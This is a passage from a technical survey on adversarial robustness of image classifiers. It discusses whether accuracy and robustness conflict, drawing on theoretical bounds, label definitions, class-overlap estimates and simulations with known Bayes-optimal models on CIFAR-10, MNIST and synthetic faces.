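Any λ above 1 thus rewards ordinary errors. In the uniform example at λ = 2, the true rule scores 20% and the cut at 0.1 scores 15%, although the cut is less accurate and no more robust. At λ = 1 the sum is adversarial risk, and the true rule is among its minimisers despite having no margin. Balanced Gaussian classes with equal spread have no margin either, and their Bayes classifier is also the optimal robust predictor, so a margin, though sufficient for accuracy and robustness to agree, is not necessary.

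Even under the revised definition, a classifier close to the true model can be extremely fragile. Suppose two Gaussian classes with unit variances have means that differ only in a few relevant inputs, with each mean at a distance of 3 from the midpoint, and add 10,000 inputs of pure noise. A linear classifier with the correct weights on the relevant inputs and weights of ±0.01 on the noise is wrong 0.22% of the time, compared with 0.13% for the Bayes classifier. Its score is typically about 9 or −9, depending on the class. An attack that changes each noise input by up to 0.18 can move the score by 18 toward the wrong class, which makes the classifier fail more than 99% of the time. The Bayes classifier ignores the noise inputs, so this attack never changes its answer. Suggala and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

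Suggala and colleagues also consider extra inputs that are always zero in the data. Weights on these inputs don't affect accuracy, so there are many Bayes classifiers. Because the inputs are always zero, gradient descent never changes their weights, which keep their random initial values. The resulting Bayes classifier has a revised adversarial risk of at least 95%. They conclude that adversarial training is still necessary.

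### Matching probabilities instead of labels

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the problem to the training loss. Classifiers usually output a probability for each class and are trained to match the true conditional probabilities p(y|x). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The usual robust error compares the model's probabilities at x + δ with the true ones at x, takes the worst δ and averages over the inputs. Pang and colleagues' self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, instead uses the true probabilities at x + δ.

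A hypothetical example shows the difference. Two inputs are equally common, and an adversary can change either into the other. The label is positive with probability 60% at one and 90% at the other.

| Model | Usual robust error | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities (60% and 90%) | 0.269 | 0 |
| 75% at both inputs | 0.063 | 0.072 |

The flat model minimises the usual robust error, because under that definition the forecast at each input has to serve for both inputs. The true probabilities minimise SCORE, as they do in general for any set of permitted shifts. But both models answer "positive" at both inputs, so they make the same classification errors with or without an attack, and the conflict here is only between their probabilities.

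This is also why Pang and colleagues leave the usual test unchanged. They assume that the most probable label stays the same within the budget, so fixed and moving labels give the same classification error. This assumption is the same distance margin that Suggala and colleagues need. Where the margin is missing, SCORE by itself does not show that the most accurate classifier is robust.

Minimising SCORE directly requires knowing how the true probabilities change with the input, and Pang and colleagues' estimates of this were too noisy to use. They therefore relate it to the usual error. If an ordinary distance replaces the KL divergence,

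|usual error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual error + C,

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. In the invented case, with the difference in the positive probability as the distance, C is 0.3. The flat model has a usual error of 0.15, so its SCORE must be at least 0.15, which is its exact value. Reducing the usual error helps at first, but below C it forces the model away from the true probabilities. In a simulation with a single input, SCORE began to rise at about this point.

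Plain distances worked poorly in training, so Pang and colleagues used the squared error between the probabilities. Their models minimise a version of the usual robust error and test the new definition only indirectly. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 and AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks:

| Network and training loss | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
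|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, KL divergence | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| ResNet-18, squared error | 82.1% | 49.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16, KL divergence | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| WideResNet-70-16, squared error | 88.6% | 63.7% |

The larger network also trained on a million generated images. Its squared-error version trained for half as many epochs, yet it had higher standard accuracy and about the same robustness. Changing the loss function therefore reduced how much standard accuracy the network gave up for robustness.

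Later models have scored much higher. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 93.7% standard accuracy and 73.7% under the same attack by training a larger network on 500 million mostly synthetic images. They kept the usual definition of adversarial error.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models published up to 2024 with ordinarily trained ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at this budget has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.3% accuracy under attack, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% standard accuracy. On average, the robust models have standard accuracy 7.6 percentage points lower than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. It is unclear from this gap whether the loss comes from the definition of adversarial error, limited data or the training method. Pang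 and colleagues themselves expect some conflict between accuracy and robustness to remain when data are limited.

### The case for keeping the original label

Much research still keeps the original label, including *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). One reason is that moved-label risk is usually impossible to measure, because moved inputs have no labels, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out. Original-label risk requires only the original input's label and the classifier's predictions on nearby inputs. It also works with noisy labels. When classes overlap, a moved input has no single true label, so moved-label risk needs a further convention, such as taking the most probable class.

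*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) addresses the same difficulty differently, by replacing the fixed budget with one that varies by input. A classifier has to keep its answer constant around each input as far as a Bayes classifier does. The Bayes classifier's robust loss then equals its ordinary loss. But calculating any other classifier's robust loss requires knowing the Bayes classifier, so it can't be done directly from a sample.

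Sometimes even unlimited data cannot supply the missing labels. In an example by Gourdeau and colleagues, the first two bits of every input are equal, and the true rule outputs either the first bit or the second. Both rules fit all possible data perfectly. An adversary who flips one of the two bits makes the rules disagree, so every classifier has a moved-label risk of at least 50% under one of the two possible truths. Gourdeau and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about the input distribution, a class of true rules is efficiently learnable in this sense only if it is trivial, meaning that it contains at most two rules and these disagree on every input.

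Nakkiran's example with inputs of −1 and 1 has the same ambiguity, because the sum and the rounded sum differ only on attacked inputs. If we declare either one to be the truth, its moved-label risk is zero and the other's is almost 100%. With a fixed label, the rounded sum is clearly more robust, whatever we assume about inputs that never occur.

The other argument for a fixed label is that small shifts rarely change what a person sees. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images, and three team members and GPT-4, a language model that can classify images, labelled each of those. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images, or 7% of the test set, no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those, the model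 and most of the people chose the same class, which differed from the original label.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%. Some of the measured errors therefore come from keeping the original label fixed, but 1,902 of the 2,629 misclassified images still showed the original class. If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%, close to the limit that Bartoldson and colleagues predict as models and datasets grow.

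The study is small, and the raters were mostly its own authors. It may also understate how often a permitted shift could change human judgement, because the attacks searched for images that fool the network, not people. The budget of 8/255 is eight steps on the 8-bit image scale, compared with about one in the panda example. The assumption that the label stays fixed is much safer at that smaller size.

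Near a class boundary, however, the assumption fails at any budget. For two balanced Gaussian classes with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, a shift of up to 0.5 can change the most probable label for 24% of inputs, and a shift of up to 0.1 can change it for about 5%. Smaller budgets affect fewer inputs, but some are always affected unless there is a gap between the classes.

### Which earlier results survive

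Whether the label should change depends on what the adversary alters. Falsifying a blood pressure reading does not change the patient's illness, so the correct diagnosis stays the same. If the blood pressure itself changes, the correct diagnosis may change too.

In linear regression, suppose the outcome follows the whole shift. The adversary can then change the error by at most r‖w − w0‖\* instead of r‖w‖\*, and the adversarial risk becomes

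AR(w) = ‖w − w0‖_Σ² + r²‖w − w0‖\*² + 2√(2/π)·r·‖w − w0‖\*·‖w − w0‖_Σ.

This is zero at the true coefficients for every norm and budget, so there is no longer a threshold beyond which they stop being optimal. Label noise no longer makes them suboptimal either, because it adds a risk of σ² that no predictor can reduce.

Often the outcome would follow changes in some inputs but not in others. In the two-input regression example, with coefficients of 1 and 10 and a Euclidean budget of 0.1, this decides which predictor is more robust:

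| What the outcome follows | True model | First input only |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 1.01 | 0.036 |
| First input | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| Second input | 0.01 | 1.18 |
| Both inputs | 0 | 1.17 |

If a shift in the second input is a measurement error, the true model's large weight on that input makes its prediction worse. If the shift is a real change that affects the outcome, the weight keeps the prediction correct, and the predictor that ignores the input does badly.

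For attacks on sensors, the outcome should clearly be held fixed. The adversary in Zhang and colleagues' state estimation problem alters the measurements but not the vehicle's actual state, so a filter has to recover the original state. The Kalman filter's disadvantage under that attack therefore doesn't depend on a disputed definition.

The comparisons between Bayes classifiers and optimal robust predictors depend much more on the definition. If the true label at a moved input is its most probable class, every Bayes classifier in those examples has a moved-label risk of zero, including the one that failed almost 100% of the time. Diochnos and colleagues make the same point about Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, which holds for original-label risk. The theorem is still relevant if the object behind the input has not changed, or if a person would still recognise its class.

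Weaknesses that come from training are harder to eliminate by changing the definition of adversarial error. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) studies a linear regression in which the input fully determines the outcome, and allows only input shifts at right angles to the true coefficients. These shifts change neither the outcome nor the true model's prediction, so any change in a trained model's prediction comes from an error in its weights.

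Hao and Zhang's result on benign overfitting also holds when the outcome changes with the perturbed input. In their setting, the norm of the fitted weights w grows without limit while the norm of the true weights w0 stays bounded, so the distance ‖w − w0‖ also grows without limit. Adversarial risk is at least r²‖w − w0‖², so it does too.

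## Limits for every classifier, and data on which accuracy and robustness agree

On some data, every useful classifier is vulnerable, so we cannot attribute the most accurate one's vulnerability to its accuracy. On other data, one classifier can be both the most accurate and the most robust. Which case applies depends largely on how close inputs of different classes are to each other.

### Inputs generated from many latent variables

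Fawzi and colleagues assume that each image x is generated by drawing d independent standard Gaussian numbers, the latent variables z, and applying a fixed function g, so that x = g(z). They also assume that g is smooth. In the simplest version, moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t, for some constant L.

A classifier divides the images among its answers, and this also divides the latent vectors. Suppose it gives answer i to a share pᵢ of the images, and let aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ). Then the share of images on which some shift of size r or less changes the answer is at least

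Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + r/L) − (1 − pᵢ)].

The proof uses concentration of measure. In many dimensions, most of the probability lies close to any boundary that splits it into sizeable parts. For Gaussian variables, an isoperimetric inequality makes this precise. If a set has probability Φ(a), the points within distance t of it have probability at least Φ(a + t). The proof applies this to the set of latent vectors z that the classifier does not assign to class i. Enlarging the set by t = r/L adds only vectors that are assigned to class i and lie within t of a vector assigned to another class. Moving z by t shifts the image by at most r, so a shift of that size is enough to change the class of any added vector. Summing the probabilities of the added vectors over all classes gives the formula.

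With two equally common answers, the formula becomes 2Φ(r/L) − 1, which is 68% at r = L and 95% at r = 2L. With ten equally common answers, the share at r = L rises to 89%. These shares do not depend on d, but the typical length of z grows like √d. If images are about as long as their latent vectors and L = 1, a shift of length 1 is 10% of an image's length with 100 latent variables and 1% with 10,000.

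An adversary who can change a classifier's answer can always cause an error, so every classifier that gives two answers equally often has an adversarial risk of at least 68% at r = L. This limit doesn't apply to a classifier that always gives the same answer, which errs only 50% of the time when the classes are balanced. The Bayes classifier therefore shares its vulnerability with every classifier that divides the images evenly.

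The limit also applies to the true labels if the image determines them. Most images would then be a small shift away from an image that truly belongs to another class, so keeping the original label fixed would make little sense. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small shifts, natural images cannot come from a smooth function of very many latent variables.

Some classifiers are less robust than the limit allows. When two answers are equally common, a flat boundary in the latent space can reach the limit exactly. If the answers instead alternate like a checkerboard with cells of width 1, the share of latent vectors within distance t of a vector with the other answer is at least 1 − (1 − t)ᵈ. For d = 100 and t = 0.1, this is almost 100%, compared with 8% for the flat boundary.

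Another theorem covers two classifiers that disagree on at most a fraction δ of the images, where neither gives the same answer to more than a fraction ½ − δ. At r = 2L, at least 83% − 2δ of the images have a single shift that changes both classifiers' answers. If a shift of 2L is small for the data, then a trained network that nearly matches the Bayes classifier would, on most images, be vulnerable to a small shift that also changes the Bayes classifier's answer.

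To get figures for real images, Fawzi and colleagues trained an image generator with 100 latent variables and estimated its smoothness. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images change class, as a share of the typical image length. "Generated images only" means the altered image must also be one the generator can produce.

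| Dataset and network | Error rate | Generated images only | Any shift | Limit for all classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 11% | 3.3% | 0.39% | 36% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.59% | 0.02% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.83% | 0.20% | 10% |

Even the adversarially trained network is 50 times less robust than the limit allows, so the limit does not explain why these networks fail. Much of the difference probably comes from the estimate of the generator's smoothness. For shifts of the latent variables, the limit does not depend on smoothness. It is 1.6% of the typical length, and the networks reach 0.25% to 0.66%. On SVHN, the more accurate network is also more robust when any shift is allowed, while on CIFAR-10 adversarial training increases both robustness and the error rate.

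### Changing the inputs without changing the information

The Bayes error, the standard risk of the Bayes classifier, does not indicate how vulnerable that classifier is. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, show this with an input whose d coordinates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The label is positive if the first coordinate exceeds ½. The Bayes error is zero, but an adversary with a maximum-norm budget of r can cause errors where the first coordinate is within r of ½, and only there, so the adversarial risk is 2r.

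Now apply an invertible map that keeps the inputs uniform but makes the label positive when the average of all inputs exceeds ½. A classifier can undo the map before it decides, so the Bayes error is still zero. The adversary, however, acts on the new inputs. The average of many independent inputs is almost always very close to ½, and shifting every input by r moves it by r. Ding and colleagues show that the adversarial risk of the Bayes classifier is now at least

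1 − 1/(4dr²).

With 784 inputs (the number of pixels in an MNIST image of a handwritten digit) and r = 0.1, the map raises the adversarial risk from 20% to at least 96.8%. A classifier that always gives the same answer would be wrong only half the time. The new inputs contain the same information about the label as the original ones, but the adversary's budget now covers most of the distance between the classes.

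A limit of the same form as the Gaussian one holds for every classifier on uniform data, with r/L replaced by √(2π)·r for Euclidean shifts. With ten equally common classes and r = 0.5, an attack can succeed on at least 94% of inputs against any perfectly accurate classifier. A shift of 0.5 is small in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, because two random points there are typically about 23 apart.

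Natural images are not uniformly distributed, so Ding and colleagues also altered real datasets in ways that leave the pictures recognisable. One operation pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1, and is invertible unless the values are pushed all the way to 0 or 1. They trained and tested each network on the same version of the data. Ordinarily trained networks stayed about as accurate on the altered data, but the robustness of adversarially trained networks changed a great deal. Changing only the brightness curve of CIFAR-10 images also affected robustness. They examined several possible causes, including the distance between classes, but found no definite explanation.

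### Classes with a gap between them

If inputs of different classes are always more than 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at budget r. It only has to assign each point to the class that contains the nearest possible input. After a shift of at most r, an input is still within r of its original class and more than r from every other class. The rule therefore meets the distance-margin condition under which Suggala and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness agree.

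Such a gap is compatible with the limit for smooth generators because it requires a jump in g, where two almost identical latent vectors produce images that are far apart. Fawzi and colleagues allow for jumps, and their bound then does not limit robustness to shifts smaller than the jump. A generator that uses a separate function for each class has such jumps.

One of Ding and colleagues' experiments, in which they rounded every pixel in MNIST to 0 or 1, fits this condition well. Any two different images then differ by 1 in at least one pixel, so their maximum-norm distance is 1. Unless the same image occurs with two labels, the classes are far enough apart for every budget below 0.5. A network trained with a provable guarantee reached 97.65% standard accuracy on these images, with an adversarial risk of at most 3.00%. On the original MNIST images, the same method could only guarantee a risk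 of at most 37.70%.

The best-known claim of this kind for unaltered image datasets comes from Yang and colleagues (2020). *Adversarial Robustness for Latent Models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2024) reports that Yang and colleagues show that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict when data are well separated. Yang and colleagues also measured several image datasets and found that the distance between classes is larger than attack budgets. However, the nearest-class rule requires knowing every possible input of each class.

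### Data with few latent variables

Javanmard and Mehrabi ask whether accuracy and robustness can also agree when the classes overlap. In their main model, the label y is +1 or −1, and k latent variables z follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and variance 1 in every direction. A matrix W turns them into a larger number d of inputs:

x = φ(Wz).

The function φ acts on each input separately and has a slope of at least c > 0. Let s be the smallest factor by which W stretches any latent vector. The proof in an earlier version, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, shows that under a Euclidean attack the Bayes classifier satisfies

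AR − SR ≤ r / (c·s·√(2π)).

If s grows faster than r, the attack eventually adds almost no errors. The Bayes classifier is then nearly optimal for both accuracy and robustness, because no classifier can have an adversarial risk below the Bayes error. A similar result holds when the label is random and its probability depends on a weighted sum of the latent variables.

In the simplest case, φ leaves its input unchanged and W stretches every latent vector by √(d/k). For balanced classes with ‖μ‖ = 1 and a budget of r = 1, the formulas in the paper give:

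| Inputs per latent variable (d/k) | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 25 | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| 100 | 15.9% | 18.4% |

The Bayes classifier is the optimal robust predictor in every row, for the same reason as with two balanced Gaussian classes of equal spread. Accuracy and robustness therefore don't conflict in these rows, and the extra inputs only reduce the damage from the attack. When the classes are unbalanced or W stretches some directions more than others, the most accurate and most robust classifiers can differ, but the theorem shows that the difference stops mattering if s is large enough.

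The result also depends on the budget staying fixed as the inputs become longer. In the simplest case, the typical length of x is about √d. If the budget is always 1% of that length, d cancels out and the bound becomes 0.01·√k/√(2π), which is 2.4% for 35 latent variables and 40% for 10,000. The same bound holds for a maximum-norm budget of 0.01, because such a shift can have a Euclidean length of 0.01·√d. The bound then depends on the number of latent variables but not on the number of inputs, which agrees with Fawzi and colleagues. Javanmard and Mehrabi cite estimates that MNIST images vary in about 14 dimensions and CIFAR-10 images in about 35. These numbers are small enough for the bound to be useful, if the model describes images reasonably well.

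Low-dimensional data do not make every classifier robust. A classifier that uses only one input gains nothing from the others, and Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that an attack raises its error rate by at least a fixed amount. At r = 1, this lower bound is 26 percentage points, regardless of d and k.

The theory was tested on images by fitting mixtures of Gaussians to the zeros and sixes in MNIST. New images drawn from the fitted mixtures have a known distribution, so the Bayes classifier can be computed. With 1, 10 and 100 latent dimensions per Gaussian, the shifts that fooled it on one sample image had lengths of 22.6, 11 and 7. The largest possible distance between two such images is 28. At r = 12, the errors added by the attack fell towards zero as the latent dimension decreased. But the attacks targeted a separately trained neural network, and the Bayes classifier was then tested on the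 resulting images. An attack aimed at the Bayes classifier might need much smaller shifts.

### Equally accurate rules away from the data

When k latent variables produce d > k inputs, there are directions in which the data never vary. Javanmard and Mehrabi's formula for the Bayes classifier gives these directions no weight, but any weight would be equally accurate, as it would for the inputs that are always zero in Suggala and colleagues' work. If the weights in the last row of the table are scaled so that the score has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, adding a weight of 3 in one of these directions leaves the standard risk at 15.9% but raises the adversarial risk from 18.4% to 97.7%. The theorem holds for only one of these two Bayes classifiers.

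Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, use this freedom to make accurate classifiers fragile on purpose. Suppose a linear classifier has weights w, and u is a direction of length 1 with u·x = 0 for every natural input. Replacing w with w + κu changes no score on natural inputs. The distance from an input to the class boundary becomes

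|w·x| / ‖w + κu‖,

which shrinks towards zero as κ grows. On the task of telling handwritten threes from sevens, Tanay and colleagues tilted a classifier in this way by up to κ = 100. The error rate stayed at 2.0% while the shifts needed to fool the classifier became smaller and smaller.

They then altered the first layer of a neural network trained on SVHN, making it respond strongly to 32 directions in which the training images hardly vary. Accuracy on the test images stayed at 92.0%, but the median length of the shifts that produced a confident wrong answer fell from 1.5 to 0.067, a factor of 22.

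Ordinary training is not designed to add such weights, but it does not reliably remove them either. In another experiment, Tanay and colleagues added a barely visible signal to as little as 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and leading networks learned to respond to it. In Javanmard and Mehrabi's linear case, adversarial training removes these weights even without information about W. A weight in an empty direction never improves the fit but increases the damage an attack can do, so minimising the worst-case loss sets it to zero.

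With a known generator, Fawzi and colleagues can also extend any classifier to altered images in a robust way. They replace each input with the nearest image the generator can produce and use the classifier's answer for that image. If a shift of length r moves a generated image x to x′, the generated image nearest to x′ is at most r from x′ and therefore at most 2r from x. Changing the answer thus takes a shift at least half as long as the shortest shift from x to a generated image with a different answer. The extension does not affect accuracy.

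### Estimates of class overlap in real images

If image classes are as far apart as Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist. By contrast, Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimate that certified robust accuracy cannot exceed 67.49% on CIFAR-10. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees the correct answer under every permitted shift. The best methods achieved 53.89% in 2017 and 62.84% in 2023, so this estimate leaves little room for improvement.

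Zhang and Sun's explanation starts from uncertain labels. A photograph that appears to show a cat may show the back of a dog, so no classifier can be sure of the answer. They argue that requiring robustness makes this worse, because a classifier must then give one answer throughout the neighbourhood of each input, where the classes may overlap more than at the input itself.

Uncertain labels on the unaltered test images can explain very little of the estimated loss. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the Bayes error for its labels is unlikely to be much above 0.5%. Nearly all of the remaining 32 percentage points must come from images close to a class boundary, and this conflicts with the measured distances between classes.

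*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) restates the formula behind the limit. The formula blurs the data by adding a random shift within the budget to every input, then assigns each blurred point its most probable label. It counts every blurred point within r of a point with a different label as an error, and elsewhere it counts only the less probable labels as errors. For the earlier example, in which x is uniform between −1 and 1, the label is the sign of x, and r = 0.1, the formula gives 10%, which is the correct minimum.

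The formula can overstate the minimum error when there is a gap in the inputs. If all inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 are removed from the example, the cut at zero makes no errors under attack, but the formula gives an unavoidable error of 2.8%. The blurring moves inputs by up to r before the attack begins, so the formula reaches zero only when the gap is at least 3r, although a gap of 2r is enough to avoid all errors. This overestimate would make the estimated limit on accuracy too low.

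Tests of trained networks also cast doubt on the estimate. At a budget of 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network correctly classified 73.7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, and the most robust network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison correctly classified 75.3%. If 67.49% were the limit at this budget or a smaller one, the attacks must have missed harmful shifts for at least 6% to 8% of the test images. That is possible, but the classes may also overlap less than Zhang and Sun estimate.

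The distance measurements have the opposite weakness, because a finite sample can make classes look separated when they are not. Suppose each of 10,000 images consists of 3,072 independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and a coin flip decides its label. No classifier can do better than guessing. Yet any two images are almost certainly more than 70 apart, because there are so many dimensions. A distance measurement would therefore make perfect classification look possible at any Euclidean budget up to 35.

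Fixed labels also hide overlap between classes. Zhang and Sun cite CIFAR-10H, in which people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, and report that more than a third of the images can receive uncertain labels. If some people see a cat and others a dog, the two classes overlap at that image. The original dataset records only one label for it, so measuring distances between classes means treating that label as certain.

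The two methods can therefore disagree about the same dataset, because one measures the distance between collected images with different recorded labels, while the other estimates how probable each class would be at images that nobody collected. Bartoldson and colleagues' relabelling test is more direct. After the attack, about 7% of the test images no longer fitted their labels. This suggests that no classifier can reach perfect accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255 if the labels stay fixed, but that the limit is well above 67%.

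## Simulations in which the data-generating model is known

In a simulation, researchers choose the data distribution, so they can attack the true model as well as classifiers trained on samples from it. If the true model withstands small shifts and an equally accurate trained classifier does not, the weakness comes from the training rather than the data.

### Synthetic faces and digits

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built datasets that resemble photographs but have a known distribution. They started from the celebrity portraits in CelebA and the handwritten digits in MNIST. For each two-class task, such as smiling versus not smiling, they fitted one model to the real images of each class and sampled new training and test images from the two models. This gave them 12 datasets of faces and three of digits.

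Each model is a mixture of factor analysers. A single factor analyser generates an image as

x = μ + Az + η.

Here μ is an average image, z is a short list of independent Gaussian numbers, the matrix A turns these numbers into changes to the whole image, and η adds a little independent noise to every pixel. Without the noise, the images would lie on a flat, low-dimensional sheet. A mixture combines many such sheets to approximate a curved surface. For digits, Richardson and Weiss used 25 sheets per class, with 6 numbers in z, and for faces they used about one sheet per thousand real images, with 10 numbers in z.

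Unlike most image generators, such a mixture has an explicit formula for its density, so Richardson and Weiss could compute the Bayes classifier exactly. Its accuracy was close to 100% on every dataset. Javanmard and Mehrabi later adopted this method for their test on zeros and sixes.

### Why the noise level matters

Richardson and Weiss prove that the robustness of this Bayes classifier depends on how the classes' noise levels compare. Suppose first that every sheet has the same noise level σ. When σ is small, the log density of an image under a sheet is roughly minus its squared distance from the sheet, divided by 2σ², so the Bayes classifier picks the class with the nearer sheet.

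Let D be the smallest distance between a sheet of one class and a sheet of the other. An image lies almost on its own sheet and at least D from any sheet of the other class. A shift of length r changes each of these distances by at most r, so it cannot change the answer if r is less than D/2. As σ goes to zero, this holds for almost every image. The proof also assumes that the sheets within a class are well separated and that they stretch their latent numbers equally. Equal stretching matters little if all sheets have the same number of dimensions, because unequal stretching adds only a constant to the log densities, while the distance terms grow like 1/σ².

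Suppose that class A has very little noise in some direction and class B has much more. A tiny step in that direction makes an image extremely improbable under A but hardly changes its probability under B. The Bayes boundary is therefore close to almost every image in A. If every component of each class has a counterpart in the other class with much more noise in some direction, the boundary is close to almost every image in both classes.

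An invented example with one input shows the effect. Class A is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, class B is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the two classes are equally common. The Bayes classifier predicts A only between about −0.032 and 0.032.

| Rule | Standard risk | Adversarial risk at r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier (A within 0.032 of zero) | 0.8% | 52.0% |
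| Wider interval (A within 0.08 of zero) | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| Always B | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The attack can push every input of class A out of the narrow interval, so the most accurate rule does worse than one that ignores the input. Widening the interval removes nearly all of this damage but lowers accuracy by about one percentage point.

With many features, robustness can require almost no loss of accuracy. Suppose each example has 10,000 independent features centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in class A and 0.5 in class B. Examples from A then have a length of about 1, and examples from B about 50. The Bayes classifier puts its boundary at a length of 2.8, so a shift of 2 is enough to make it misclassify every example from A. A boundary at 25 also makes practically no errors, and shifts shorter than 20 almost never move an example across it. The true model is fragile here because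 its boundary follows the exact ratio of the class densities in a region with almost no data.

Richardson and Weiss stress that their theorems do not depend on the number of inputs. This is true in the limit as the noise goes to zero, but for a fixed noise level, the distance to the boundary can grow with the number of inputs. In the last example, with one input instead of 10,000, the boundary is only 0.028 from the centre.

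The result can also occur with non-Gaussian data. Suppose a feature takes one of 256 values and nearly always has the same value in class A, while every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring in class B. Changing this feature by one step then changes the Bayes classifier's answer for almost every input in A.

### Attacks on the true model

Richardson and Weiss made two versions of their data. In the symmetric version, every sheet has a noise level of 0.01. For the asymmetric version, they added one broad component to each class, centred near the average of all images and with a noise level of 0.5. They then moved test images step by step in the direction that most favoured the other class, until the Bayes classifier changed its answer. These are the average Euclidean lengths of the shifts:

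| Task | Symmetric data | Asymmetric data |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Smiling or not smiling | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Digit 0 or 6 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

An average shift below 1.5 left face images almost indistinguishable from the originals, while a shift of about 3 changed them visibly. The altered faces began to take on features of the other class on the symmetric data, but the alterations were imperceptible on the asymmetric data. The Bayes classifier is the most accurate possible rule for both versions of the data, so its accuracy does not determine whether it is robust.

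The attack may have missed shorter shifts, but on the symmetric data we can check its results against the theory. For the male and female faces, the average distance from an image to the nearest sheet of the other class is 6.2. Half of that is 3.1, close to the measured 3.3.

The fragility in the asymmetric version comes from two broad components that Richardson and Weiss added by hand. They did not test a rule that ignores these components, but it would probably be much more robust. If the broad components produce a share q of the images, and the other components are the same in both versions, the Bayes classifier for the symmetric data would lose at most about q in accuracy and would stay robust on the remaining images. For a small q and a budget between about 1 and 3, the true model would then be far from optimal under attack.

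Richardson and Weiss count an attack as successful when it changes the classifier's prediction. They average only over images that the classifier initially got right, so every successful attack also causes an error if the image's true label stays the same.

### Classifiers trained on the symmetric data

The symmetric data provide a clean test of training methods, because a classifier that is both accurate and robust certainly exists. Richardson and Weiss trained three kinds of classifier on each of the 15 datasets:

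- a convolutional neural network, the usual kind of network for images at the time;
- a linear support vector machine, which looks for a flat boundary as far as possible from the training examples;
- a radial-basis support vector machine, which scores an image by its similarity to training examples and can therefore have a curved boundary.

The network and the linear machine were fragile on all 15. The table gives the average length of a successful shift on five of the datasets:

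| Task | Bayes classifier | Radial-basis machine | Neural network | Linear machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 2.23 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 2.39 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 2.36 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Digit 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 2.69 | 1.84 | 1.09 |
| Digit 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.83 | 2.22 | 1.02 |

The accuracy-optimal model is the most robust of the four in every row. Accuracy on unaltered test images does not reveal this difference, since the network classified 98% to 100% of them correctly and the linear machine 100%. The linear machine is already trained to maximize the margin, which suggests that no flat boundary can separate these classes robustly. As in Nakkiran's first example, the set of available rules is too simple to include a robust one.

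The network's weakness has a different cause. Richardson and Weiss varied its width and depth and increased the number of training images to one million, but its robustness did not improve significantly. They also trained a network on an even simpler source, in which each class consists of noisy copies of a single face. The best boundary for this source is a flat plane halfway between the two faces, which is very robust, but the network still learned a fragile rule.

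They also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the prediction under attack. Only one setting gave a robust network, and that network was considerably less accurate than the Bayes classifier. The Bayes classifier shows that the data do not force a choice between accuracy and robustness, although a researcher who saw only the trained networks might conclude that they do.

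The evidence for the radial-basis machine's robustness is weaker than the evidence for the network's fragility. The attack failed on 4% to 26% of the images, depending on the dataset, and the averages leave those images out. Those images may have been especially hard to attack, or the attack may have got stuck, since the machine's score can be almost flat away from the training examples and the attack needs a slope to follow. Richardson and Weiss repeated some of these tests with the stronger, slower Carlini–Wagner attack and found similar distances, but that attack also relies on slopes. The radial-basis machine was also less accurate on most of the face datasets, with a low of 86% for brown hair.

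### From synthetic to real images

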